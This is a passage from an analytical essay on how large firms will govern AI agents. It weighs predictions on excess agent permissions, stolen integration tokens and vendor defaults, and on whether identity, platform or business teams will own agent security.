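| At large firms, business units answer for the agents that do their work, under central rules | Salesforce at the drug-services company | Weak | Surveys still name security and IT more often than business owners |

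The first prediction could become as uninformative as Gartner's, because an investigator can find some unnecessary access in almost any agent. A loss should count toward the prediction only if the product offered a narrower permission that would have let the agent do its job and prevented most of the loss. Researchers should also check how many agents that caused no harm had too much access. If 90% of all agents have too much access, finding it in 90% of the losses is not evidence that the access caused them.

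The prediction about tokens has the closest precedent, since Drift was an AI chat agent. Google's investigators also saw several thefts that used tokens from Gainsight, another product connected to Salesforce. An agent that works across mail, files and customer records needs more connections than a scheduling app, and each connection gives a thief another possible way in.

Existing agents will probably not get new default settings mainly where customers run the agents or control the setting. A vendor that runs the whole service can sometimes change a setting for everyone within days, as Railway did, though Snowflake took more than two years.

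Evidence that vendors react to public losses is weaker than the number of examples suggests. Journalists write about a default that exposed millions of records, but hardly anyone reports that a vendor made a setting safer before anyone lost data. A fair test would use vendors' release notes to list the changes that made defaults safer, then check which of them followed a public loss.

### Three possible owners

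Judging by phones, an existing central team will take over security for agents. The team in charge of laptops often became responsible for phones too, and the identity team already issues and cancels the accounts and tokens that agents need. In its June forecast, Gartner treats poor machine identities as a main source of risk, which supports this prediction. However, only 9% of respondents to Baron's survey said the identity team decides what agents can access. That team could cancel the mailbox agent's token within minutes, but it wouldn't know whether a customer deserved a $40 refund.

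The record from cloud computing suggests that agent security will fall to a platform team, which builds the shared system that a firm's engineers use. Such a team could add approval steps and deletion delays to that system once and cover every agent the firm builds, as Datadog did with its security fixes. This should work well for coding agents, but it would work badly for an agent that comes inside a sales product, because the platform team may never see it. A wholesaler with 400 employees probably has no platform team.

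The history of SaaS suggests that business units will take on security for agents, because the department that proposed an application often ended up controlling it. Gartner's April announcement similarly recommends that the business areas that know the data own the MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to it, and set limits before any agent connects. These departments can judge whether a result is right, but they also gain the most from launching quickly. Under central rules, the security team would set the most access an agent could have and could switch it off, while the department would be responsible for what the agent did within those limits.

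The third outcome seems most likely for agents that do a department's own work at large firms, because neither central team can judge the results. This prediction is still weak. In Baron's survey, 18% of respondents said a business or product owner is responsible when an agent does something unintended, while 28% said security and IT are. If that order hasn't reversed by the end of 2028, phones will have been a better guide than SaaS.
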